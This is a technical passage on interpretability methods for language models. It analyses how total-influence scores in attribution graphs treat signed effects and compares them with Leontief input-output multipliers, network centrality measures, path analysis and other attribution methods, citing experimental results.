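A higher replacement score is thus weak evidence that a transcoder reproduces each step of the computation better. Even if the loss per step stays the same, merging a chain of near-duplicates raises the score, whether or not the original model repeats the computation.

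The advantage of cross-layer transcoders holds beyond one prompt. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared replacement scores on 260 prompts in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher, even when both types had about the same number of parameters, though the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". The review also tested per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output. The connection made their reconstructions of the MLP outputs more accurate but generally didn't improve their replacement scores. The reviewers suspect it passes on errors from earlier layers.

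Both scores can also be computed for a hand-picked part of a graph by counting everything outside it as an error. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this with Gemma-2 2B's graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight labeled groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". Together, the groups had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated version used 21 features in five groups and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. So 30% of walks from the logit reach a token without leaving the 21 features, compared with only 53% for the program's 458.

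### What the walk does not model

The random walk is only a way of adding up shares. For a given prompt, the network's activations are fixed, and all of a node's inputs act on it together, so P's score of 0.833 doesn't mean that P affects the output in 83% of runs.

The probability that a walk visits a node is also different from the node's causal effect. In the example, 83% of walks pass through P, but removing P does not change the logit, because the effects of Q and R cancel. Removing M, which only 17% of walks visit, lowers the logit by 2.

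An older method for image classifiers had a related problem. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) ran the same kind of walk from a class such as "elephant" back toward the image, after dropping negative weights and scaling the rest to sum to one. The paper identified this walk as an absorbing Markov chain and used the visit probabilities to map the parts of the image that matter for the class. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, because many walks pass through neurons that aren't specific to either animal.

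The remedy was a second walk from an artificial "non-elephant" output, which has the weights of "elephant" with their signs reversed. Subtracting the second map from the first cancels out the neurons that both walks visit equally often. This takes only one backward pass, because visit probabilities depend linearly on where the walk starts. Tracing the difference between two logits serves a similar purpose in attribution graphs.

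Birardi and Paulo tested whether the most visited features control the answer. For each of the 49 states other than Texas, they took a prompt about that state's capital, suppressed features tied to the state, and amplified features from the Dallas graph to see whether the model's answer changed to "Austin". It changed for 40 states when they used features from their automatic groups, and for 38 when they used the human groups for Dallas. Random features never changed the answer to "Austin", and features chosen by influence alone, about 100 at a time, did so for only 6 states, although they carried more total influence than the automatic groups.

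This test favors features that are specific to one state, so it doesn't show that the influential features are irrelevant to the answer. A "capital" feature may lie on many of the paths in all 50 graphs, and the model may need it to name any capital, but amplifying it wouldn't favor Austin over Sacramento.

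## Input-output multipliers and network centrality: the same formula in older fields

The sum over all paths is much older than attribution graphs. Economists have used it since the 1940s to trace how industries depend on one another, and sociologists since the 1950s to rank people within a group. The same algebra fits any system whose parts act on one another in fixed proportions, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that one field borrowed from another. The older work is useful here because economists and sociologists worked out when the sum predicts the effect of changing or removing a part.

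### Leontief's model of an economy

Wassily Leontief, who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973, described an economy as a table of sales between sectors. This invented economy has two sectors, with sales in billions of dollars:

| Seller | Sales to energy | Sales to manufacturing | Sales to final users | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Manufacturing | 40 | 0 | 80 | 120 |

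Energy firms buy goods worth 40 and sell energy worth 50. The difference of 10 is the sector's value added, which covers wages, capital and profit. Manufacturing has a value added of 90.

Each dollar of energy takes 40/50 = 0.80 dollars of manufactured goods, and each dollar of manufactured goods takes 30/120 = 0.25 dollars of energy. Leontief assumed that these input coefficients stay fixed when output changes. Let C be the matrix of coefficients, with sellers in rows and buyers in columns, as in the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022). If x lists the gross outputs and d lists final demand, then

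x = Cx + d

x = (I − C)⁻¹ d = d + Cd + C²d + …

The matrix (I − C)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. Economists usually write A for C, but the matrix A in an attribution graph uses the transposed layout, with targets, which correspond to buyers, in the rows.

Each term of the series is a round of purchases. If final users want one more dollar of manufactured goods, manufacturers need 0.25 dollars more energy. To supply it, energy firms need 0.20 dollars more manufactured goods, which take another 0.05 dollars of energy, and so on. In total, manufacturing output rises by 1.25 dollars and energy output by 0.31 dollars. Their sum, 1.56, is the output multiplier of manufacturing. The multiplier for energy is 2.25.

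One dollar of new demand raises gross output by 1.56 dollars, but this overstates the new goods available to use, because gross output counts the energy once when energy firms sell it and again in the price of the goods made with it. Value added counts it once. Energy adds 0.20 dollars of value per dollar of output and manufacturing adds 0.75, so the extra value added is 0.3125 × 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.75 = 1.00. The whole economy has a gross output of 170 but a value added of 100.

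In an attribution graph, the scores of the token and error nodes sum to one, and this total is like value added. The pruning threshold applies to the larger sum over all nodes, which is a kind of gross output.

The closest match to total influence is in Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019), in *Production Networks*, a review of how shocks spread between industries. They calculate each industry's Domar weight, which is its sales divided by GDP (gross domestic product, the economy's total value added):

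λ(j) = β(j) + Σ a(i, j) × λ(i), summed over all buyers i

β(j) is the share of consumer spending that goes to good j, and a(i, j) is the share of good j in the costs of industry i. Total influence follows the same backward rule, with the probabilities of the output tokens in place of consumer spending. In the example, energy has a weight of 0.20 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.5, and manufacturing has a weight of 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 1.2. Manufacturing can exceed one because the two sectors trade in a loop. A feature can't, because an attribution graph has no loops.

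In the model of Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, labor accounts for part of every industry's costs, so the shares of goods in those costs sum to less than one. This makes the series converge even when the network has loops. Like token and error nodes, labor is an input that nothing else in the graph produces.

Sales between sectors are never negative, but effects between features can be. In the P-Q-R-M example, R lowers the logit. Sales also divide a limited supply. A barrel of oil that one factory buys isn't available to another, and what a sector takes in, including its value added, equals what it sells. A feature's effect isn't divided this way, so P passes all of the +10 it receives to Q and again to R.

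### Shares of the buyer's inputs or of the seller's outputs

Leontief's coefficients describe where a sector's inputs come from. In 1958, the economist Ambica Ghosh divided each sale by the seller's output instead of the buyer's, which gives coefficients that describe where a sector's products go. Manufacturing buys 60% of all energy, so Ghosh's coefficient for that sale is 0.6 (30/50). Leontief's is 0.25 (30/120), because energy makes up 25% of manufacturing's costs.

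In Ghosh's model, supply drives output. If energy firms add one more dollar of value, energy output rises by 1.25 dollars and manufacturing output by 0.75. Economists have criticized the model as a theory of production, because manufacturers would have to turn extra energy into extra goods without additional labor.

Attribution graphs use the buyer's scaling, since each row of A contains shares of what the target receives. The seller's scaling, under which each node's outputs sum to one, would make the ranking useless. A walk forward from any node would end only at a logit or a dead end, so in the P-Q-R-M example, which has one logit and no dead ends, all six nodes would score 1. With several logits, the scaling would show how a feature divides its effects among them, but not how much of any logit's input the feature supplies.

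### Removing a sector from the table

Economists have a counterpart to ablation called hypothetical extraction. They delete a sector's row and column from the table, hold final demand for the other sectors fixed, and recompute output. If they remove energy in the example, manufacturers no longer sell goods worth 40 to energy firms and produce only the 80 that final users buy. Gross output falls from 170 to 80, with 50 of the loss in energy and 40 in manufacturing.

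The result follows from the Leontief inverse without recomputing anything. If L is that inverse and x(k) is the output of sector k, then

loss from extracting k = x(k) × (output multiplier of k) / L(k, k)

For energy, this is 50 × 2.25 / 1.25 = 90. Dividing by L(k, k) prevents double counting when a sector indirectly buys its own products.

In this calculation, manufacturers still produce 80 after their energy supplier is removed. The usual justification is that they import the energy instead. Extraction therefore measures how much activity in the table is connected to a sector, not how a real economy would cope without it.

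The same operation on an attribution graph gives total influence. Deleting P from A, without rescaling the remaining shares, cuts every backward walk through P. The share of the logit's influence that reaches a token falls by 0.833, which is P's score. In a graph without loops, this loss always equals the deleted feature's score. Ablation reruns the model instead of editing the table, so its result may differ.

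### When sales predict the effect of a shock

Extraction stays inside the table, but economists also want to know what happens outside it when a sector becomes less productive. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives a simple answer for small shocks:

% change in total output ≈ (sector's sales / GDP) × % change in its productivity

If energy firms in the example produce 1% less from the same inputs, GDP falls by 0.5%, because their sales are 50% of GDP, even though their value added is only 10%. The same loss of productivity in manufacturing lowers GDP by 1.2%.

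Surprisingly, nothing else about the network matters. In *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (2025), Baqaee attributes this to perfect competition, in which every firm takes prices as given. All users then value one more unit of a good at the same price, so shifting a unit from one user to another gains nothing. The loss from having less of the good therefore depends only on its price and the quantity lost. The theorem describes the economy after it has fully adjusted. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%.

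A large shock can change the sales share itself. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to cover this case. After a series of supply cuts, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, because firms could not easily replace oil and spent more on it as it became scarce. By 1980, a given shock to oil production did four times as much damage as it would have done in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi found that such nonlinear effects almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

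Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi avoid the problem by assuming that each industry spends fixed shares of its budget on its inputs, whatever their prices. The Domar weights then never change, and the formula is exact for shocks of any size if output and productivity are in logarithms. If buyers can easily switch to another good, spending on the scarce good falls and the damage is smaller than predicted from sales. Self-repair in a language model similarly reduces the damage from an ablation, because other components partly compensate for it.

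Rigid supply chains have the opposite effect. Firms that can't immediately change their production plans run short of inputs and pass the shortage on to their customers. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) concludes that one sector's failure can then do more harm than Hulten's theorem implies, and gives semiconductors as an example.

Complete removal can also have effects that a small change doesn't. Baqaee reports that when manufacturing firms in Belgium lose 1% of their suppliers, their costs per unit rise by about 0.3%. Under the assumptions of Hulten's theorem, these costs would not rise. Dew-Becker's *Tail Risk in Production Networks* ranks sectors by "tail centrality", the effect of a large negative shock. This ranking differs greatly from the ranking by sales. In a benchmark case, tail centrality depends on how close a sector is, on average, to final production.

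Ablation removes a feature entirely, so it resembles these large shocks more than the small ones in Hulten's theorem. But even for small changes, total influence lacks the guarantee that sales shares have, which requires every use of a good to be equally valuable at the margin. P's activation contributes +5 to the logit through Q and −5 through R, and the model has no prices to equalize these effects.

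### From supply chains to social status

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, connected sales shares with the measures that sociologists use to rank people in a network. They call their list of sector weights the "influence vector":

v = (α/n) × [I − (1 − α)W′]⁻¹ 1

Here n is the number of sectors, α is the share of labor in production, and 1 is a vector of ones. Each row of W shows how one sector's purchases of goods are divided among its suppliers, and it sums to one, like a row of A. W′ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. At each step back through the supply chain, a share α of the weight goes to labor and the remaining 1 − α goes to the suppliers.

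Suppose α is 0.5 and an economy has 100 sectors, all of which buy from the same one of the 100. That supplier has a weight of 0.505, and each of the others has a weight of 0.005. A shock to the supplier therefore reaches the whole economy, however many sectors there are.

Counting direct customers isn't enough to find such suppliers. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two economies whose sectors have the same numbers of direct customers. In one, the large suppliers all depend on a common supplier, and shocks to that supplier can cause much larger swings in total output. Longer paths matter in an attribution graph for the same reason.

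Each sector's entry in the influence vector also equals its share of total sales. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the vector is closely related to a centrality measure by the sociologist Phillip Bonacich. MIT's lecture *Input-Output Analysis* (2022) treats the Leontief inverse and Katz-Bonacich centrality as the same answer to the question of which firms are systemically important. *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* (2026), which models how information spreads between financial markets, derives one solution and interprets it as both.

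Leo Katz introduced his index in 1953 for groups in which each member names others, such as friends or preferred colleagues. A simple count of nominations treats a nomination from an outsider the same as one from the most popular member. Katz therefore also counted indirect nominations and multiplied each link in a chain by an attenuation factor below one, so that longer chains count for less. *Economic Networks* gives a general version for weighted links:

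κ(i) = 1 + β × Σ w(i, j) × κ(j), summed over all nodes j

w(i, j) is the weight of the link from i to j. Here β is the attenuation factor, not a share of consumer spending. It must be below 1/r, where r is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the link matrix, or the sum over long chains can grow without limit. An attribution graph has no loops, so r is zero and any β works.

Total influence is this index with no attenuation (β = 1) and with the constant 1 replaced by the token's probability at each logit and by zero everywhere else. With β at 0.5 in the P-Q-R-M example, P would fall from 0.833 to 0.208 and tie with Q and R, while e1 would fall to 0.104. Attenuation would keep long chains of near-duplicate features from using up so much of the pruning budget, but it would also lower the scores of input tokens and early features just because they are far from the output.

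The direction of the count matters as much as the attenuation. *Economic Networks* ranks the nodes of a four-node graph first by the links they send and then by the links they receive. The node with no incoming links ties for first place with a score of 5 when links sent are counted, and comes last with a score of 1 when links received are counted. The error in the published pseudocode for attribution graphs is that it reverses the direction in this way.

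Charles Hubbell made sociology's connection to Leontief explicit in the title of his 1965 paper, *An Input-Output Approach to Clique Identification*. He let links differ in strength and gave each person a separate amount of status from outside the network, just as each sector in Leontief's model has its own final demand. Total influence also allows outside weights to differ between nodes, and puts all the weight on the logits.

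### Negative weights and averages of opinions

Katz assumed that a link to someone important always helps. In 1987, Bonacich published a version in which it can hurt, because β may be negative:

c(i) = Σ (1 + β × c(j)), summed over the contacts j of i

In a line of three traders, A and C can each deal only with B. With β = 0.5, A and C each score 4 and B scores 6. With β = −0.5, A and C each score 0 and B scores 2. The positive value suits the exchange of information, since a well-connected contact knows more, while the negative value suits bargaining, where B can play A and C off against each other.

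A negative β changes the sign at every step throughout the network, whereas edges between features have their own signs, so one feature can excite some targets and inhibit others. The matrix formula still works with mixed signs, but its terms can no longer be read as shares of a total.

Noah Friedkin's total-effects centrality, published in 1991, comes closer to the scaling in attribution graphs. It is based on a model of how people influence one another's opinions. Each person's final opinion is a weighted average of other people's final opinions and the person's own initial opinion:

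y = αWy + (1 − α)x

V = (1 − α)(I − αW)⁻¹

The vectors x and y contain the initial and final opinions, each row of W sums to one, and α is the weight people give to others. V(i, j) is the total effect of j's initial opinion on i's final opinion. A person's centrality is their average total effect on everyone else. If two people listen only to each other and α is 0.5, raising one person's initial opinion by one point raises the other's final opinion by a third of a point.

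The rows of Friedkin's weight matrix sum to one because the model treats opinions as weighted averages. These weights are the coefficients of the process being modeled, so V gives the result of an intervention. The signed direct effects in an attribution graph are also such coefficients, but once researchers convert them into shares, a sum over paths is not guaranteed to equal the effect of an intervention.

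### What kind of thing is flowing

In 2005, the network researcher Stephen Borgatti argued that every centrality measure assumes a particular kind of flow. Flows differ in the routes they take. A parcel goes by the shortest route, while money wanders and may pass through the same hands repeatedly. Flows also differ in whether the thing is handed over or copied. A parcel leaves the sender, but a person who passes on an attitude keeps it and can influence several people at once. Borgatti simulated different flows and found that the standard formulas give correct answers only for the flows they were designed for. For example, counting how often a person lies on the shortest route between others works for parcels but not for gossip.

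Total influence treats the flow as a parcel that travels backward from the logit to one source at a time. In the forward direction, the model copies effects, so P sends its full effect to Q whether or not R also receives it.

Copying alone does not make the score inaccurate. Suppose R added 5 to the logit instead of subtracting 5. The logit would be 12, P's score would still be 0.833, and removing P would lower the logit by 10, which is 0.833 × 12. The score matches the effect of removal in this way for any feature in the local replacement model if all effects are non-negative, there are no bias terms, and the activation functions pass positive inputs through unchanged. Each target then loses the same share of its activation as it loses of its input, and these shares multiply along paths. The match fails in the original example because R's effect is negative.

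### Path analysis keeps the signs

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis around 1920, before any of these measures existed, to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Wright drew an arrow from each cause to each of its effects and gave the arrow a positive or negative coefficient. The coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the effect changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay fixed. A variable's effect on another through a chain of arrows is the product of the coefficients along the chain, and its total effect is the sum over all such chains.

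The signed total effect in an attribution graph follows the same rule, with virtual weights as coefficients. A unit of P's activation adds 0.5 to the logit through Q and subtracts 0.5 through R, so its total effect is zero.

Wright also turned signed coefficients into shares. If the causes of a variable are uncorrelated and nothing else affects it, their squared coefficients sum to one, and each square is the share of the variation its cause explains. If the causes are correlated, there is also a joint term, which can be negative. Two causes that always rise and fall together and have equal and opposite coefficients add nothing to the variation, because the joint term cancels their squares. The shares in A have no joint term, so Q and R each keep 0.417 of the logit's input even though P drives both.

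Path coefficients, which researchers estimate from correlations, describe differences across a population, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. If a feature such as "this is a math problem" were equally active on every prompt in a set of math problems, it would explain none of the variation between them, but it could still be necessary for every answer.

### Attention rollout and relevance propagation

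Researchers summed influence inside neural networks well before attribution graphs took their present form in 2025. In 2020, Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced attention rollout for transformers. Attention weights are never negative and sum to one for each position, so rollout can use them directly as shares of influence. It averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer and gives half of each position's weight to the position itself to represent the residual stream. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

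Suppose a model has two layers and that, in each, the second position gives attention of 0.6 to the first position and 0.4 to itself. Adjusting for the residual stream changes these shares to 0.3 and 0.7. The first position can attend only to itself. The first token therefore contributes a total share of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 to the second position's final state.

Rollout sums over paths, as total influence does, but it uses attention weights, which show only how much one position reads from another, not what the information does. A head can attend strongly to a token and add almost nothing to the residual stream, or add something that lowers the logit of the answer. Rollout also leaves out the MLPs.

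Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 for image classifiers. It starts from the value of an output and passes it backward through the network. In its basic form, the method divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their signed contributions, and the total stays constant from layer to layer. In the P-Q-R-M example, where the logit is 2, Q receives +5, R receives −5 and M receives 2. P receives +5 from Q and −5 from R, so its relevance is zero.

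The basic rule therefore handles this cancellation correctly, but when a unit's inputs nearly cancel, small errors in them produce large errors in the relevance scores. For example, inputs of +5.0 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so their shares are 50 and −49. One common remedy adds a small constant to the denominator. Another drops the negative contributions, which gives the same rule as the backward walk that produced the elephant and zebra maps. These methods impose conservation on the network as a bookkeeping rule, whereas in an economy it holds because every purchase is also a sale.

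Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw on both methods. They use the term "attribution graph" for something different from a graph of features. Their nodes are the tokens or sentences of a prompt and of the model's response, and their edges measure how much each earlier piece of text affects a later one. They set negative effects to zero, scale the inputs of each node to sum to one, and calculate

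Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

The sum A + A² + A³ + ⋯ equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, the matrix B of total influence. Walker and Ewetz cite attention rollout as a precedent for the scaling and relevance propagation as a precedent for suppressing negative signals. Their graph has no error nodes, so all influence traces back to the prompt, even if the method that measured the edges missed part of what the model did.

To test the scores, they deleted sentences from the prompt in order of influence and measured how quickly the original response became less likely. Scores based on the whole graph beat scores based on direct effects alone in all 120 comparisons, which covered four models, three datasets, five ways of measuring edges and two versions of the test. This is good evidence for counting indirect paths, at least between pieces of text.

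The evidence for scaling and for dropping negative effects is weaker. Walker and Ewetz repeated the deletion test on 100 questions with each constraint relaxed. They report the area under the curve of falling probability, where lower is better. The Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters gave these results:

| Edge measure | Non-negative and scaled | Non-negative, not scaled | Signed, not scaled |
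|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting sentences | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the explanations worse. With edges from deleting sentences, scaling clearly helps, and helps more in the 14-billion-parameter model (0.139 with scaling and 0.183 without). With edges from attention and gradients, the unscaled version does slightly better in the smaller model, and the two tie in the larger one.

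Keeping negative effects makes little difference in these results. Among the unscaled versions with edges from deletion, it changes the score from 0.212 to 0.214 in the smaller model and from 0.183 to 0.180 in the larger one. Walker and Ewetz show an example in which signed influence alternates in sign and keeps growing, but that version also lacks scaling. They did not test a version that keeps the signs and scales the inputs by the sum of their absolute values, which would limit the growth and still allow opposite effects to cancel.

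## What is lost when signs are discarded

Total influence adds up everything that reaches the output through a node, whether it raises or lowers the logit. In the P-Q-R-M example, P therefore ranks first, although removing it would leave the logit unchanged. Keeping the signs gives a very different ranking, but ranking by net effect can also miss parts of the mechanism.

### The signed total effect

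The signed total effect of a node is the sum of its effects on the logit along all paths, with signs kept and no rescaling. Each path contributes the node's activation times the virtual weights along the path. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that signed contributions along different paths simply add, so paths that share edges need no special treatment. One backward sweep gives the sum for every node:

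T(s) = D(l, s) + Σ [D(t, s) / a(t)] × T(t), summed over all features t

T(s) is the signed total effect of s on the logit l, D(t, s) is the direct effect of s on t, and a(t) is the activation of t. Dividing by a(t) avoids counting activations more than once along a path.

In the example, P supplies all the input to both Q and R, so its signed total effect is 1 × 5 + 1 × (−5) = 0.

| Node | Total influence (absolute values) | Total influence (negatives set to zero) | Signed total effect |
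|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0 |
| e1 | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0 |
| Q | 0.417 | 0.714 | +5 |
| R | 0.417 | 0 | −5 |
| M | 0.167 | 0.286 | +2 |
| e2 | 0.167 | 0.286 | +2 |

The signed total effects of all tokens, error nodes and bias terms sum to the logit. In the example, e1 contributes nothing and e2 contributes the full 2, all of it through M. So M carries the whole net logit, but it is the only feature that the 80% threshold removes.

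Setting negative effects to zero doesn't solve the problem, because P still ranks first. The result may even be harder to interpret correctly, because R has a score of zero and drops out of the graph. A reader would see P supporting the logit through Q but would not see the route that cancels this support.

This variant also misses support that works through inhibition. A feature that inhibits R raises the logit, because R lowers it. Both edges on that path are negative, so setting them to zero gives the feature no credit, whereas taking absolute values counts the path.

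### Why a net effect of zero can mislead

Both routes from P are real parts of the mechanism. Removing R alone raises the logit from 2 to 7, and removing Q alone lowers it to −3. Ranking nodes by the size of their signed total effect would keep Q and R but drop P, leaving two strong features with no visible cause.

Weakening a feature can also have a large effect even when removing it changes nothing, because its effects may cancel only at full removal. The features of Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the input passes a threshold. Suppose R has a threshold of 6 and a researcher halves P's activation, so that the inputs of Q and R both fall from 10 to 5. Q still adds 2.5 to the logit, but R now outputs zero, so the logit rises from 2 to 4.5.

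Researchers have found opposing routes in real models, for example in indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". Attention heads called name movers raise the logit of the correct name, and negative name movers lower it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored the edges of this circuit by how much ablating them changes the gap between the two names' logits. Edges from name movers got mostly negative scores, because ablating them shrinks the gap, and edges from negative name movers got mostly positive scores. A component that drove both kinds of head equally could have a net effect near zero even though it affects both.

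Near-cancellation also makes signed estimates unreliable. *AtP* (2024) studied a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each node. For some of the nodes that the method underestimated most, indirect effects of the opposite sign canceled most of the direct effect. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect in one case and 12.2 times in another, while the median ratio among all nodes with a direct effect was 0.77. At a ratio of 12.2, a 10% error in the direct effect is larger than the total effect. The paper's remedy is to block the gradient at one downstream layer at a time, which stops the direct and indirect effects from canceling. This greatly improved the estimates for the neurons that the original method had missed most badly.

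A signed score also needs a single, well-chosen target. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Both effects favor "basketball", but if signed effects were averaged over the two logits, the negative edges would lower the features' scores. Taking absolute values or tracing the difference between the two logits avoids this.

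Total influence is an absolute score, suited to identifying which nodes take part in producing the output. Problems arise when a researcher ranks nodes by total influence and reads the ranking as showing which ones change the result, a question better suited to the signed total effect.

### Counting supporting and opposing paths separately

Summing the paths that raise the logit separately from those that lower it partly answers both questions. A path raises the logit if it has an even number of negative edges (including none) and lowers it if the number is odd. This small change to the calculation needs only arithmetic on the matrix A, but it is not an established method and has no experimental record.

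Let A⁺ contain the shares that come from positive direct effects and A⁻ the shares that come from negative ones, so that A = A⁺ + A⁻. For each node, E(s) is the total strength of its even paths and O(s) is the total strength of its odd paths. Adding a positive edge to a path leaves its type unchanged, and adding a negative edge switches it:

E(s) = Σ [A⁺(t, s) × E(t) + A⁻(t, s) × O(t)]

O(s) = Σ [A⁺(t, s) × O(t) + A⁻(t, s) × E(t)]

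Both sums run over all targets t. At each logit, E starts at the token's probability and O starts at zero. The sweep then runs from the last layer to the first, as for the usual score.

Adding the two equations gives the rule for total influence, so E + O is the usual score. Subtracting them gives

E(s) − O(s) = Σ [A⁺(t, s) − A⁻(t, s)] × [E(t) − O(t)]

which is the same rule with the signs restored to the shares. A program that already computes total influence can therefore run the same code a second time on A⁺ − A⁻ and recover E and O from the sum and the difference. In the example, the results are:

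| Node | Even paths | Odd paths | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.833 | 0 |
| e1 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Q | 0.417 | 0 | 0.417 | +0.417 |
| R | 0 | 0.417 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| M | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 | +0.167 |
| e2 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 | +0.167 |

P keeps its high score, but its two columns show that half of its influence opposes the other half. The columns also distinguish Q from R, which the usual score ranks equally. A researcher could keep every node that ranks highly by either the sum of the columns or the size of their difference. This would keep P, which explains why Q and R are active, and make M more likely to stay in the graph.

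The difference is the signed and scaled score that Walker and Ewetz did not test. Its size can't exceed total influence. It isn't the same as the signed total effect, because the split divides each input by the sum of the absolute inputs, while the signed total effect divides it by the target's activation. When a node's inputs partly cancel, these divisors differ, and the two measures can give different sizes and even opposite directions for a feature's net effect.

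### How much of the output cancels

How often signs change a ranking depends on how much cancellation there is. Oskin measured it for the logits of a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The parts were 46,080 individual MLP neurons and attention channels, and the measure was each part's direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token. Oskin ranked them by contribution and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total, using three definitions of the total:

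| Total | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | 53 |
| Sum of positive contributions | 11,974 |
| Sum of absolute values | 23,971 |

The rows are medians over the same 115 predictions, so they differ only in the treatment of signs. The opposing contributions were typically 20 times as large as the net in this model, and 7 times as large across 18 models.

Oskin regards the net as the right total and the larger counts as artifacts, but the count of 53 also depends on which total is chosen. If the opposition is 20 times the net, the support is 21 times the net, so the strongest supporters reach 90% of the net with about 4% of all support. The opposition cancels almost all of the remaining 96%. The count therefore shows how few components could supply the net contribution, but it doesn't show that the others contribute nothing.

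Experiments partly support the smaller number. Removing the 13 strongest contributors was typically enough to change the prediction. Eight components were typically enough to produce the right token when everything else at the final position was set to zero, but finding them required a search. The same number of components from the top of the ranking produced the token in only 7% of cases.

Oskin also compared how specifically the rankings pick out components that support the predicted token, by dividing the fall in that token's logit after removal by the average change in all other logits. Removing the top 4 components by signed contribution gave a ratio of 3.6, compared with 2.0 for the top 4 by absolute value. For the top 64, the ratios were 5.5 and 3.2. The absolute ranking does worse because it includes components that strongly suppress the token, and removing them can raise its logit.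 This is a drawback only if the aim is to find supporting components, and a researcher may instead be looking for features that suppress an answer.

Oskin also tested whether models contain circuits that suppress particular tokens, using pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, X in one and Y in the other. In the context where the model predicts X, removing the eight components that push Y down most strongly changed the prediction to Y in 8% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight components that support X changed the prediction in 30% to 72%. The components that pushed Y down did so no more than they pushed down other tokens. Oskin concludes that the opposing mass is mostly a side effect of how the model manages its residual stream, not a rival circuit.

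This weakens the case for absolute values, since much of what they count may have no specific role in the prediction. It doesn't refute the case, because GPT-2 does have negative name movers. Oskin's figures also describe neurons and attention channels. Transcoder features are much sparser, so they may cancel more or less than neurons do.

### Selecting parts by magnitude

Two studies tested the effect of selecting parts of a model by the absolute value of their scores. Neither study used total influence as the score, but taking absolute values discards the signs in the same way.

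*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark for circuit discovery, which means finding a small set of edges that reproduces a model's behavior on a task. An edge's score is positive if the edge improves performance on the task and negative if it harms performance. The benchmark has two measures, which reflect the same distinction between what changes the result and what takes part. The first rewards circuits that perform the task as well as possible, and the standard method for it ranks edges by signed score. The second rewards circuits that match the full model, including its weaknesses, and the standard method for it ranks edges by absolute score.

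Nikankin and colleagues found that choosing edges by magnitude alone often produced circuits that misrepresented the model, because it could include too many edges with negative scores. They instead reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value. They combined this with integer programming, which chooses all edges at once instead of one by one. On the test data, the combined method matched the full model more closely than the standard method did in four of six cases and less closely in two.

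The reserved share probably didn't cause the improvements in those four cases, because adding it to integer programming made no difference there on the validation data. It did make a difference in the other two cases, both with Gemma-2, but there the combination did worse than the standard method on the test data. Without integer programming, the reserved share improved three of the six validation scores and worsened the other three. The biggest gain was on GPT-2, where the distance from the full model fell from 0.041 to 0.022. The best share also varied between models and tasks. A fixed quota of positive edges is therefore not a reliable way to correct the errors that selection by magnitude can cause.

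An edge's sign can vary between samples of the same task. Nikankin and colleagues computed edge scores on ten samples and found that the sign changed between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on indirect object identification and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Removing edges whose scores were not reliably positive or negative improved task performance in all six validation cases, but in four of them it made the circuits match the full model less well. Some of these edges therefore seem to matter to the computation even though they don't consistently help the answer. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so its signs don't vary between samples, but a feature that supports the answer on one prompt may oppose it on another.

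Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, scored the individual weights of two transformers trained to predict the next step of a proof. They set the 10,000 weights with the highest absolute scores to zero and compared the result with removing random weights from the same matrices. Across nine tasks and two models, removing the top-ranked weights raised the loss more than removing random ones did in 16 of 18 cases. In the other two, the loss fell, so the model predicted the correct step better.

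Sheng and Fu note that ranking by absolute score can select connections with opposing effects. In both exceptions, which involved the same task, the loss fell only slightly, by 0.03 and 0.0008, compared with a rise of 1.2 in the most affected cases. The absolute ranking mostly found weights that mattered. But when supporting and opposing weights are removed together, their effects can offset each other, so the loss may change little even if the weights are important.

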